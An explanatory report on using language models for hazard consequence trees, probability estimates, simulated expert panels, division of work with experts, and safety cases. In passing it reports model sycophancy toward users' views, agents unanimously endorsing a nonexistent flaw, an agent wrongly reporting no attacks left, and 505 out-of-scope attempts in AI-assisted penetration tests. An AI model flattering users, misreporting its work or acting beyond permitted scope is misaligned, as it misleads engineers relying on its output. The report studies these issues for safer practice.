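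Teams should therefore delete opinions from the documents, keep the evidence, and start a new session. For example, they can delete "The valve is perfectly adequate" but should keep "the valve passed its last twelve tests".

Asking separately for harms and for reasons they would not occur has indirect support from a study by Bhalla and Gligorić, which had models consider the opposite premise before answering debate questions. They scored each model by the base-10 logarithm of how many times more often it gives an answer when the user pushes toward it than when the user pushes away. With this method, Claude Opus 4.6's score at high certainty fell from 1.40 (a ratio of about 25) to 0.02 (a ratio close to 1). But the method pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 further toward contradicting the user. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic made some models worse.

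These were one-word answers, and nobody seems to have tested the method on a consequence tree. Asking why a rupture would not occur is also leading, so a model may invent a safeguard in response. The two lists are most useful side by side, with each safeguard checked against the plant's equipment.

More specific instructions can reduce sycophancy. In *FIGS*, a prompt with rules about holding a position under pressure and drawing proportionate conclusions cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate from 27.4% to 8.2%. A stricter, purely factual prompt cut sycophancy further on all four models tested, but made responses somewhat less empathetic. The stricter prompt is probably the better choice for hazard analysis, though not for counseling.

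The evidence for using a second model as critic is mixed at best. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which describes a method for finding software flaws, reports that more than 80 agents unanimously agreed that a nonexistent security flaw was real, even though some had been assigned to attack the claim. A single practical test disproved it. A critic with access to the equipment list or a simulator is therefore likely to be more useful than several critics that see only the tree.

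None of this helps much when the user's breakdown is incomplete. In the tool by Tetteh and colleagues, one rule has the model state the current scope and ask whether to extend it, and another has it name areas where it may have missed hazards and invite the engineer to add some. They tested their rules only as a set, so the separate effect of these two is unknown. A simple addition is to run the request once with the breakdown and once with only the plant description, then have an engineer examine whatever appears only in the second tree. The engineer should list the likely gaps before reading either tree, because people can also anchor on a list they have just seen.

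## Putting probabilities on the branches

Even when every branch of a tree is valid, risk assessors need a probability for each one to decide which deserve money and attention. A language model will estimate a probability for any branch a user names. Early models did this badly. The product safety professionals who rated ChatGPT 3.5 gave its likelihood scores some of their lowest marks. Current models forecast far better, but most of the evidence comes from fairly common events, and the worst paths in a tree lead to very rare ones.

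### What the number on a branch means

As in the reactor example, each branch probability is conditional on everything earlier on the path. For three steps A, B and C, with the bar meaning "given",

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

If an analyst asks a model how often operators miss alarms, the answer describes operators in general on ordinary days. The reactor tree needs the probability that an operator misses an alarm when cooling has just failed, perhaps with a dozen other alarms sounding. The analyst should therefore include all the events leading up to the branch in the request.

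Probabilities can be checked for consistency before they are checked for accuracy. The probabilities at a node should sum to 1, provided the branches don't overlap and cover every outcome. If the relief valve can stick half open, "opens" and "fails" don't cover every outcome, and the node needs a third branch. A specific scenario also can't be more likely than a general one that includes it, so "the operator misses the alarm and the vessel ruptures" can't have a higher probability than "the vessel ruptures". People often break this rule, an error called the conjunction fallacy, because extra detail makes a story easier to believe, and long paths in a consequence tree contain a lot of detail.

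Betting on probabilities that fail these checks can lose money. An analyst who gives the valve a 0.95 chance of opening and a 0.15 chance of failing should be willing to pay 95 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the valve opens, and 15 cents for one worth $1 if it fails. The two tickets cost $1.10 and return $1, so the analyst loses 10 cents whatever the valve does. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), which tests a model against the rules of probability, describes this guaranteed loss as the classical argument for consistency.

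Software should multiply the probabilities along each branch. *AlphaBet* (2026) requires its forecasting agent to use code for chained probabilities, but instructs it to skip the code if it would have to invent the inputs, because the result would still be a guess.

### A dependence the tree leaves out

The relief valve's failure probability of 0.01 might come from tests with clean gas. In the plant, the valve has to open during a runaway reaction, which could foam up and foul the relief line. Suppose fouling raises the probability of failure to 0.2. Both paths to a rupture pass through the valve, so the rupture rate becomes

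0.1 × (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01) × 0.2 = 0.00218

or about 2.2 in 1,000 a year, twenty times the original figure. One rupture in 9,200 years has become one in about 460.

Ordinary estimation errors change the result much less. If the true probabilities for the cooling, the alarm, the operator and the valve were all 50% higher than in the original table, the rupture rate would rise only by a factor of 3.4. None of the checks would reveal the fouling, since 0.2 and 0.8 sum to 1 just as 0.01 and 0.99 do. To find it, someone has to ask at each safeguard whether anything earlier on the path could have disabled it.

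Dependence matters just as much when an analyst combines separate risks. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. If each of the 18 had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent and 10% if they always occurred together.

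### Whether a model's numbers fit together

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' individual and conditional probabilities, and at most 0.21% of the pairs satisfied every consistency constraint exactly. Most pairs needed only modest adjustments to satisfy them, though, so the size of the inconsistency is more informative than its existence.

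Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured that size using the law of total probability,

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

where z runs over the possible states of something the model can't observe directly. In the reactor, the chance that nobody shuts it down is 0.01 × 1 for a silent alarm plus 0.99 × 0.1 for a working one, or 0.109. A model that gives those branch figures but answers 0.2 when asked directly is contradicting itself. On the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), the gap is 0.71.

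Potash gave seven models short records, such as an inspection log that points to one of three faults, and asked for each term in a separate session. Each item had a known correct answer, so the test measured accuracy as well:

| Model | Average gap between its own answers | Average error against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
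| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Every model's probability estimates were more consistent with each other than with the true values. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's own estimates averaged only 1.5 percentage points, but its error of 0.34 against the true values corresponds to about 8 points for a probability near 50%.

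When the records stated every number, the synthetic items required only calculation, and no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. The gaps were largest for claims that were true only if several linked sub-claims were all true, with evidence given in words such as "usually". For these claims, the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. A path in a consequence tree has much the same form, and most of the evidence for it is also verbal.

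The gap is useful as a warning because a team can calculate it without knowing the right answer. Answers with a gap above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of answers with a gap of 0.1 or less, partly because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But a team can't tell from the gap which estimate to keep. Gemini's direct answer was usually worse than the total built from the parts, while the reverse was true for Haiku and DeepSeek, so breaking a question into branches doesn't automatically improve the estimate. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording and would shrink if a user averaged several runs, but Gemini's largely persisted.

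### Simulated experts in cyber risk models

Many branches have no failure records, so analysts ask experts to estimate the probabilities. In the Delphi method, experts estimate separately, see what the others thought, and can then revise. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used both people and language models as the experts. They built nine models of cyberattacks, each of which multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker each year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of several steps, and the experts had to estimate each one assuming that the previous step had worked.

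Nine human experts estimated how the figures for one ransomware scenario would change if attackers had increasingly capable AI systems. Each expert gave 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, with ranges and reasons. Five personas running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 then did the same exercise. Only the personas supplied the AI-related estimates for the other eight scenarios.

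The personas' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, the increase in total risk calculated from the humans' estimates was in some cases more than ten times that calculated from the personas'. The personas also sometimes gave a lower figure for a more capable AI system, even though, according to the prompt, it could do everything the weaker one could. Murray and colleagues suggest that the personas may have judged how relevant each benchmark task was, or that the ranking of tasks by difficulty was wrong, but the answers are inconsistent under either explanation.

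The human experts' uncertainty about very large losses grew with the AI system's ability, while the personas' showed no clear pattern. Narrow ranges can lower an estimate even when the best guess stays the same. For quantities, the study uses a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

With invented figures of 1, 2 and 21, the mean is 5. If a persona keeps the 2 but narrows the range to between 1 and 3, the mean drops to 2. This helps explain why, oddly, giving attackers current AI tools lowered the expected damage in the espionage scenario.

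SaferAI, which built the models, acknowledges in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that they treat the risk factors as independent and that nobody has yet checked the models against real incidents. A commenter objected that attacks would be more frequent if they became very profitable. The objection is serious because the average of a product can be much larger than the product of the averages. If half of all years bring 10 attacks costing $1 million each, and the other half bring 100 costing $10 million each, multiplying the averages gives about $300 million a year, but the true average is $505 million. SaferAI replies that modeling the link between profit and frequency would require more expert estimates, which might be poor.

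### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz kept the feedback round that Murray and colleagues had left out when they used personas. In Scalable Delphi, five personas receive the same evidence, and each gives an estimate with a reason. A mediator model summarizes the spread and the disagreements anonymously, without recommending a number. The personas then revise or confirm their estimates, and the program combines them.

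The true values for most risk estimates are unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on a quantity they could check, the share of tasks that various AI agents completed on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The panel predicted one agent's score from descriptions and results of the others. In the latest version of the paper, the correlation with the real scores is between 0.91 and 0.98 for the two frontier models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. On Cybench, the only benchmark published early enough to be in their training data, the average errors were 4.5 and 4.9 percentage points. When the models had to recall the scores without any evidence, the errors were 18.9 and 13.4 points, so memory doesn't explain the result.

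The uncertainty ranges were less reliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases. Because feedback brings the personas' estimates closer together, Lorenz and Fritz recommend the spread of first-round estimates and the disagreement between different models as better measures of uncertainty.

They also reran three studies that had used human experts. One asked how likely an attacker was to succeed in developing malware with AI help. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one human panel by 5.0 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. A second human panel differed from the first by 16.6, so how well a model "agrees with experts" depends a good deal on which experts. The other two were the ransomware exercise of Murray and colleagues and a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels:

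| Quantity (median estimate) | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers, with the most capable AI (10 without AI) | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker a year, with the most capable AI (200 without AI) | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Sea-level rise by 2050, strong warming | 120 mm | about 65 mm | about 65 mm |
| Average ransom, with the least capable AI | $550,000 | $180,000 | $175,000 |
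| Average ransom, question reworded | – | $575,000 | $575,000 |

The panels' probabilities were close to those of the human experts, but their counts and their estimates for distant dates diverged. The two models' own estimates of sea-level rise by 2300 under strong warming differed by a factor of 2.6. No simple correction would work for the counts, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower figures than the human experts and Claude Opus 4.1 gave much higher ones.

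The ransom question shows why a question about a conditional quantity needs to state the condition. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The researchers wanted the average loss among victims who pay, updated for attackers with AI. Four of the five personas in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims. That was a fair reading, because the question asked for the average over all successful attacks. But if the risk model also multiplies by the payment rate, it counts the 30% twice and the expected ransom falls to about $50,000. Once the question specified victims who pay, every persona started within 6% of $550,000.

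Feedback made the misunderstanding worse in one panel. The only Claude persona with the intended reading cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after the feedback showed it was an outlier. The $165,000 appeared only in the Claude personas' longer reasoning traces, not in their written reasons. A simple precaution is to have each panelist restate the quantity being estimated, with its condition and units, before giving a number.

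The human version of the ransomware exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to SaferAI. GPT-5.1's panel took 11 minutes and cost about $11, so a team can easily rerun the estimates when new evidence arrives. But the panel may not weight that evidence correctly. When Lorenz and Fritz added a few years of recent measurements to the sea-level briefing, GPT-5.1's median for 2300 under strong warming fell sharply, from 1,178 to 941 millimeters, even though none of the measurements departed from the earlier trend by more than 0.2 millimeters.

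Adding more models to a panel may not help much, because their forecasts can be far from independent. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' forecasts for 104 soccer matches had an average correlation of 0.943, and combining them barely improved on the average model.

### How accurate model forecasts are

The best AI systems now perform about as well as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on ordinary forecasting questions such as who will win an election. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed.

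A live contest avoids that problem. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten, trailing by 12 points.

Some of these scores depend heavily on market prices, which a risk analyst won't have for an event such as the failure of a particular relief valve. For part of ForecastBench, forecasters receive the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten that price.

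Branches also require conditional forecasts, and the evidence that models make these well is weaker. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found models significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that models were still behind the best superforecasters. A new benchmark is forthcoming.

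A conditional forecast can also mislead someone who is choosing a safeguard. Suppose half of all plants are dangerous, and 90% of the dangerous ones have a second alarm but only 10% of the others do. With the alarm, the chance of a rupture over a plant's life is 4% in a dangerous plant and 1% in the rest; without it, 8% and 2%. The alarm halves the risk everywhere. Yet plants with the alarm rupture more often, 3.7% against 2.6%, because most of them are dangerous. To find the effect of installing it, the analyst has to average over both kinds of plant in their true proportions:

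P(rupture | install) = 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 1% = 2.5%

against 5% without the alarm. Potash's models handled this adjustment well when the prompt included the full table of counts. In a real plant, somebody first has to notice that danger affects both the choice of alarm and the chance of a rupture.

### Rare events

Forecasting contests usually report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, but *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) warns that a low score alone doesn't show how much a model has learned from the individual question. A low score shows almost nothing when events are rare. For example, if an event has a true probability of 1 in 1,000, a perfect forecast scores 0.00100 on average and a forecast ten times too high scores 0.00108. In the reactor tree,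 overestimating the valve's failure probability tenfold would make the estimated rupture rate ten times too high.

Checking small probabilities against outcomes takes too long. Even 3,000 trials with no event would not rule out a probability of 1 in 1,000, because at that probability 3,000 trials would still produce no event about 5% of the time. The tests of language models also use much larger probabilities. Potash used only items with probabilities between 10% and 90%, and two of the three benchmarks in Scalable Delphi have 40 tasks, so the smallest success rate above zero is 2.5%. The panel could also see the scores of similar agents, but an unprecedented accident has no similar cases to consult. Success on these tests is therefore poor evidence that a model can distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

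Agreement with experts doesn't show that a model's probabilities are accurate. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate from 46 experts for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. A simulated panel that also answered 1.5% would match the experts, but both could be wrong by a factor of ten. The chemical engineers who analyzed the same ammonia store gave estimates for one event that differed by a factor of 25,000, so some fields hardly have an expert figure to compare with.

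An event tree partly solves this problem because it breaks a rare outcome into more common steps. An engineer can count cooling failures and use a simulator to see how often operators miss an alarm. It is harder to estimate how often the valve fails during a runaway reaction, because ordinary tests don't reproduce those conditions. The team can calculate the tree with a valve failure probability of 0.01 and again with 0.2. If the decision changes, testing the valve with fouled pipework would be more useful than consulting another panel of personas.

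## How to divide the work between experts and the model

The order in which experts and the model work can change the tree. An engineer who has cleaned out a relief line will probably think of fouling when asked what could stop the relief valve from opening, but might miss it when reviewing a finished tree that already gives the valve a failure probability of 0.01.

Siddique distinguishes four arrangements:

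- Drafting first: the model writes the analysis and experts review it.
- Separate work: experts and the model analyze the system without seeing each other's results, and a lead analyst merges them.
- Formatting only: experts do the analysis, while the model fills in templates and cross-references standards.
- Experts first: experts finish their own analysis, then give it to the model and ask what is missing.

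He calls drafting first the default in current research, because it appears to leave people with nothing to do but check.

### How a draft can narrow a review

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias leads to errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the tool didn't flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies both terms to language models that use other software. In a consequence tree, accepting an invalid branch is an error of commission, and overlooking the fouled valve is an error of omission.

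Siddique describes four ways a model's draft can cause reviewers to leave out hazards. First, reviewers tend to think within the draft's categories. If a draft for a home-care robot sorts hazards into collisions and mechanical failures, a reviewer can easily add another collision but may not think of a resident with dementia who doesn't understand the robot's warning signal. Second, checking the draft takes effort away from searching for missing hazards. Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking, because it has a clear end and shows progress. Third, reviewers who think of a hazard that isn't in the draft may doubt it and drop it, because the model has processed far more safety analyses than they have. Fourth, a manager who sees a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule, in Siddique's example from 40 hours to 24.

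### Siddique's formulas

Let h be the share of safety issues that an expert finds alone and m the share that the model finds. Siddique sets h at 0.85 and m at 0.65. For drafting first with one reviewer, the expected share is

m + (1 − m) × r × h

where r is how much of the reviewer's normal ability remains after reading the draft. Siddique multiplies one factor for each effect: 0.8 for framing, 0.3 for attention, 0.7 for doubt and 0.6 for the shorter schedule. This makes r about 0.10, so the reviewer finds under 9% of the issues that the model missed, and the total is 68%.

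For separate work by k experts and the model, the formula is

1 − ρs − (1 − ρ)(1 − h)ᵏ(1 − m)

Here ρ is the share of issues on which everyone succeeds or fails together, and s is the chance that they all miss such an issue. With ρ at 0.3, s at 0.4 and three experts, the result is 88%.

Formatting only gives h × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5), or 84%, which allows for a 3% chance that the model's clerical work spills over into the analysis and affects half of the issues. Experts first gives

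h + (1 − h) × 0.7 × 0.7 × m

or 90%. One 0.7 is the chance that experts accept a valid suggestion. The other is the share of the model's ability that remains after it has read the experts' list.

Siddique chose the factors behind these results as illustrations, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering, so the results are not a strong case against drafting first. The paper also makes an arithmetic error when it states that the model must find 74% of issues for drafting first to match the expert alone. Its formula gives 84%.

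The comparison isn't even, either. The 88% for separate work uses three experts, while the other figures use one. Without the model, the same three experts would reach 87.8%, so adding it gains them about 0.1 points. And only the formula for separate work includes shared blind spots. The table recalculates every arrangement for one expert with the same blind spots throughout:

| Arrangement | Siddique's figure | One expert, same blind spots |
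|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 85% | 78% |
| Drafting first | 68% | 66% |
| Separate work | 88% (three experts) | 84% |
| Formatting only | 84% | 76% |
| Experts first | 90% | 81% |

When compared on equal terms, having experts and the model work separately is the first arrangement to outperform experts without the model, and the model raises a lone expert's coverage by almost seven points. The model therefore seems most valuable to small teams, although the 88% figure suggests the opposite.

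Siddique writes that lost time would also weaken the experts' initial analysis when experts go first, but the formula for that approach leaves this out. If those experts also lose 40% of their time and ability, the result for experts first falls from 90% to 67%, one percentage point below drafting first. Managers may be less tempted to cut the schedule when there is no draft, but the ranking of the two approaches depends on that assumption. A 40% cut in time probably also reduces the findings by less than 40%, because people tend to find the obvious hazards early.

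All four formulas measure only recall, so invalid branches don't count against any arrangement.

### Measured effects of a draft

No published trial seems to have compared safety engineers' hazard analyses with and without a model, but an experiment on code review is close enough to give a rough value for r. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024), 29 developers reviewed short programs with planted problems, either from scratch or starting from a review by GPT-4. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from them reported a median of 50%, the same as those who worked from scratch.

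If the draft had not affected the developers, they would probably have found about half of the remaining 58%, for a total of 71%. They added about 8 points instead of 29, so r was roughly 0.28. Siddique's factors give 0.17 without the one for a shorter schedule, which the experiment didn't impose. The estimate is crude, since it mixes an average with a median and the problems GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too. Still, it suggests that the effect is real and that Siddique somewhat overstates it.

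The draft also affected where developers looked. Reviews that started from GPT-4's comments covered 371 different lines of code in total, compared with 484 for reviews written from scratch. Reviews also took longer with the draft, averaging 56 minutes instead of 42, though that difference could be due to chance. Newer models would write better drafts, but r won't necessarily improve, because it describes how people react to a draft.

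Errors of commission, in which reviewers accept a wrong suggestion, can be larger. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A safety team that tries a model on a few familiar pumps before moving to a new process would give its reviewers much the same experience.

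Siddique also takes a 2023 field experiment with 758 consultants as direct evidence that how people and AI divide the work determines whether AI helps. In that experiment, AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the model's abilities. But the 19 points are the difference between people with and without AI on a particular kind of task, so they are weak evidence about whether the expert or the model should go first. The models have also changed a great deal since 2023.

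Not every study finds an effect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial of a chatbot that prepared reports for doctors before consultations. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the reports from those of doctors who didn't. The doctors evidently weren't copying the reports wholesale, although this test could easily miss a few diagnoses that they overlooked.

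### The case for drafting first

The best recent evidence for giving the model a leading role comes from penetration testing, in which people attack a computer network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 testers eight hours on identical networks. The 20 who could use a coding agent all began by handing it the whole task. They averaged 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 for the other 20, and 13 of them reached the internal network, compared with 3 of the others. The agent working alone produced 22 findings but never reached the internal network.

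This result is far better than Siddique's formula would predict. That is probably partly because an agent can try an attack and see whether it works, whereas a draft consequence tree can't be tested that way. The testers also kept redirecting the agent as it worked, rather than only reviewing a finished document.

Even so, the unaided testers made 16 findings that no assisted tester did, 11 of them of high or critical severity. Of the 13 assisted testers who reached the internal network, 12 entered through the same application. Two unaided testers got in through a gateway that no assisted tester managed to exploit. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) summarizes similar results from brainstorming, where people with AI help produce more ideas but often less varied ones. One assisted tester stopped when the agent reported that no attacks were left.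 Another received a similar report, asked the agent to keep looking, and got in. The assisted group also made 505 attempts on systems outside the permitted area, compared with 8 by the unaided group.

A draft also helps people who don't know where to begin. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 students look for failures in a shopping chatbot, for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 without. Their average success rate was 4.0% without help and 14.2% with it. Of the students, 24 said the AI's suggestions led them to attacks they might not have imagined, but six described being anchored by the suggestions.

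The students accepted the AI's judgments and reports too readily. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. The AI reported a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students recorded the same type of failure in 96% of those. Park and colleagues counted only 51 of the attempts as successful, so the students probably passed on many false alarms.

Drafting first also makes more sense as models improve. For it to match the expert alone, r must be at least

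(h − m) / ((1 − m) × h)

With Siddique's values, that is 0.67. If the model finds 80% of issues instead of 65%, the requirement drops to 0.29, about what the code reviewers achieved. In medicine, models may already be accurate enough that clinicians lose little by relying on them. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with a customized GPT-4. Clinicians who saw its opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Without AI, the score was 75%. The model alone scored 87% according to the results section and 90% according to the abstract. There is no comparable evidence that a model alone outperforms engineers at finding hazards.

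The other advantages of a draft don't require a complete one. An empty template gives everyone the same format. A short list of headings, such as "maintenance" or "loss of power", can get a stuck analyst started without supplying the branches. Speed is an advantage when the alternative is no analysis, or when a team is updating a tree that experts have already built.

### When people go first

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, tested an approach close to having experts work first. In ten workshops, 54 people brainstormed the possible impacts of a companion chatbot or a program for allocating donor kidneys, some using the Futures Wheel. Half of the workshops had an AI tool that offered hints on request. An earlier version volunteered ideas, and participants found it intrusive. Groups mostly used the tool when stuck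 or running out of time, and fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from it.

Groups with the tool produced 48% more benefits, risks and mitigations for the chatbot than groups without it. The paper reports a 22% increase for the kidney program, but the counts in its results table give an increase of 41%. The increase in risks was much smaller, from 80 to 96 for the chatbot and from 42 to 46 for the kidney program. With only two or three workshops each with and without the tool, one talkative group could account for the difference. The tool seems to have helped more with proposing mitigations than with finding risks. One participant said that the group became "less critical" of the tool under time pressure.

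Experts remain prone to automation bias even when they make their own judgment before seeing the model's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Across 560 assessments, they changed a correct judgment to a wrong one 38 times and made the opposite change 29 times. Time pressure made the errors larger when experts switched to a wrong judgment, but it didn't make those switches more frequent.

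The experts' answers can also anchor the model. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, when clinicians gave their diagnoses first, the model's own list included all three in 48% of sampled cases, even though it was instructed to disregard them. The figure was 3% when the model wasn't given the clinician's diagnoses. A model that is given the experts' tree may likewise repeat it and add little. Running the model without their tree avoids this problem.

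*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) describes using models to add to an expert analysis of software that plans radiation therapy. Experts had already analyzed the software twice, listing 290 failure modes the second time. Staff then prompted four models for more and discarded any that the earlier analyses contained. Of 190 suggestions, 79 were relevant and new, but only 3 scored above the team's threshold for high risk. All three concerned unclear responsibility, such as each person assuming that somebody else had checked the plan. The models' risk scores averaged 110, compared with 36 from the experts, so ranking the suggestions by the models' scores would have hidden the important ones among less important ones. People might also have found those three in a third analysis without models, but the study did not test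 this.

The case for using the model's help is stronger for probabilities. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites a preregistered study in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasts even when its instructions made it overconfident. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns that people who all consult the same AI can lose the independence that makes pooling their forecasts useful. Experts should therefore write down their own probabilities before they see the model's.

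### A procedure with checks

Separate work followed by a search for gaps combines the best-supported parts of these arrangements:

1. The team agrees on the starting event, the plant description, the level of detail and an empty template. It also fixes the experts' hours before anyone runs the model.
2. At least two experts build their trees separately, without the model, and save dated copies. An expert working alone should still do this step.
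3. Someone else runs the model in a new session, with the same plant documents but not the experts' trees. When Tetteh and colleagues had their tool analyze itself, one of the hazards it listed was details leaking in from an earlier session.
4. The team merges the trees and labels each branch "people only", "model only" or "both". Reviewers who can't see the labels judge whether each branch is valid.
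5. In another new session, the model receives the merged tree and a request for missing branches. The reviewers check its additions in the same way.
6. The model or ordinary software formats the result, and an expert confirms that no branch has changed or disappeared.

Experts should help write the model's instructions. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that financial auditors are less likely to follow up warnings from data tests they didn't help develop. Engineers may treat a model's suggestions the same way.

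The most useful check is to count the valid branches in the final tree that only the experts found. Suppose the tree has 60 valid branches, of which 32 were found by both the experts and the model, 18 by the model alone and 10 by the experts alone. If those 10 include a severe outcome, the experts' separate work was clearly worthwhile. If the experts alone found almost none, the model may be very good, but the experts may also have had too little time or seen the model's draft. The dated copies and a record of hours can help show which explanation is right. Severe branches should be counted separately, because a team could otherwise raise the count by adding trivial ones.

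Teams that do start from a draft can measure how much it narrows their search. Someone deletes ten known, valid branches from the draft and gives it to half of the reviewers, while the other half get only the plant description. If the first group finds an average of two of the ten branches and the second finds six, r is 2/6, or about 0.33. Adding a few invalid branches to the draft would also test for errors of commission. The exercise could show whether training engineers to work with models helps. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) recommend such training in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* but note that its effectiveness still needs testing.

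## How a model-generated tree should enter a safety case

After a team has checked its consequence tree, an outsider such as a regulator or customer often has to decide whether the system may operate. In aviation, nuclear power and several other industries, the operator argues its side in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organized, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular context. The context matters because people can misuse almost anything; *Trusta* (Chen, Deng and Du) gives the example of house bricks.

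### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts from a top claim, which the writer breaks down into smaller claims until evidence, such as a test record, can support each one. Arguments explain why the evidence supports the claims. According to Odu, Belle and Wang in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, the most popular notation for drawing a case labels claims as goals, arguments as strategies and evidence as solutions. The drawing resembles a consequence tree, but its branches run from a claim to the reasons for believing it.

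For the reactor that loses its cooling, the top claim might be that the vessel will rupture less than once in 5,000 years of operation. The event tree supports this with its figure of one rupture in about 9,200 years, and test records support the failure probabilities in the tree.

A defeater is a reason the argument may fail. News of several ruptures at identical plants would count against the claim itself. A faulty pressure gauge would make the valve's test record unreliable. The fouled relief line leaves the test record accurate but insufficient, because tests with clean gas don't show that the valve will open against foam. With the fouling included, the estimate is one rupture in about 460 years, which makes the claim false. The team has to answer each defeater with new evidence, a design change or a weaker claim, or list it as unresolved.

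### What each use of the tree demands

Using the tree as a source of candidate hazards requires the least trust in the model. If a model suggests that foam could block the relief line, an engineer can inspect the line and the safety case can cite the inspection, so the argument doesn't depend on the model. The team needs separate evidence for every hazard it accepts and a good reason for every one it rejects, because wrongly rejecting a real hazard leaves it out of the analysis, just as if it had never been suggested. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* proposes storing each candidate with its source, assumptions, checks and review status. Reviewers should open the source, since a model can cite a real manual for a claim the manual doesn't contain.

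A model can also challenge an argument that people have already written by looking for defeaters. *CoDefeater* (2024) is an early example. Of the 90 papers in the Fraunhofer review, 14 were on defeaters and assurance cases (which include security cases as well as safety cases), and nine of those relied mainly on prompting. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that existing tools could generate cases and defeaters, but that reviewing a whole case was still mostly manual.

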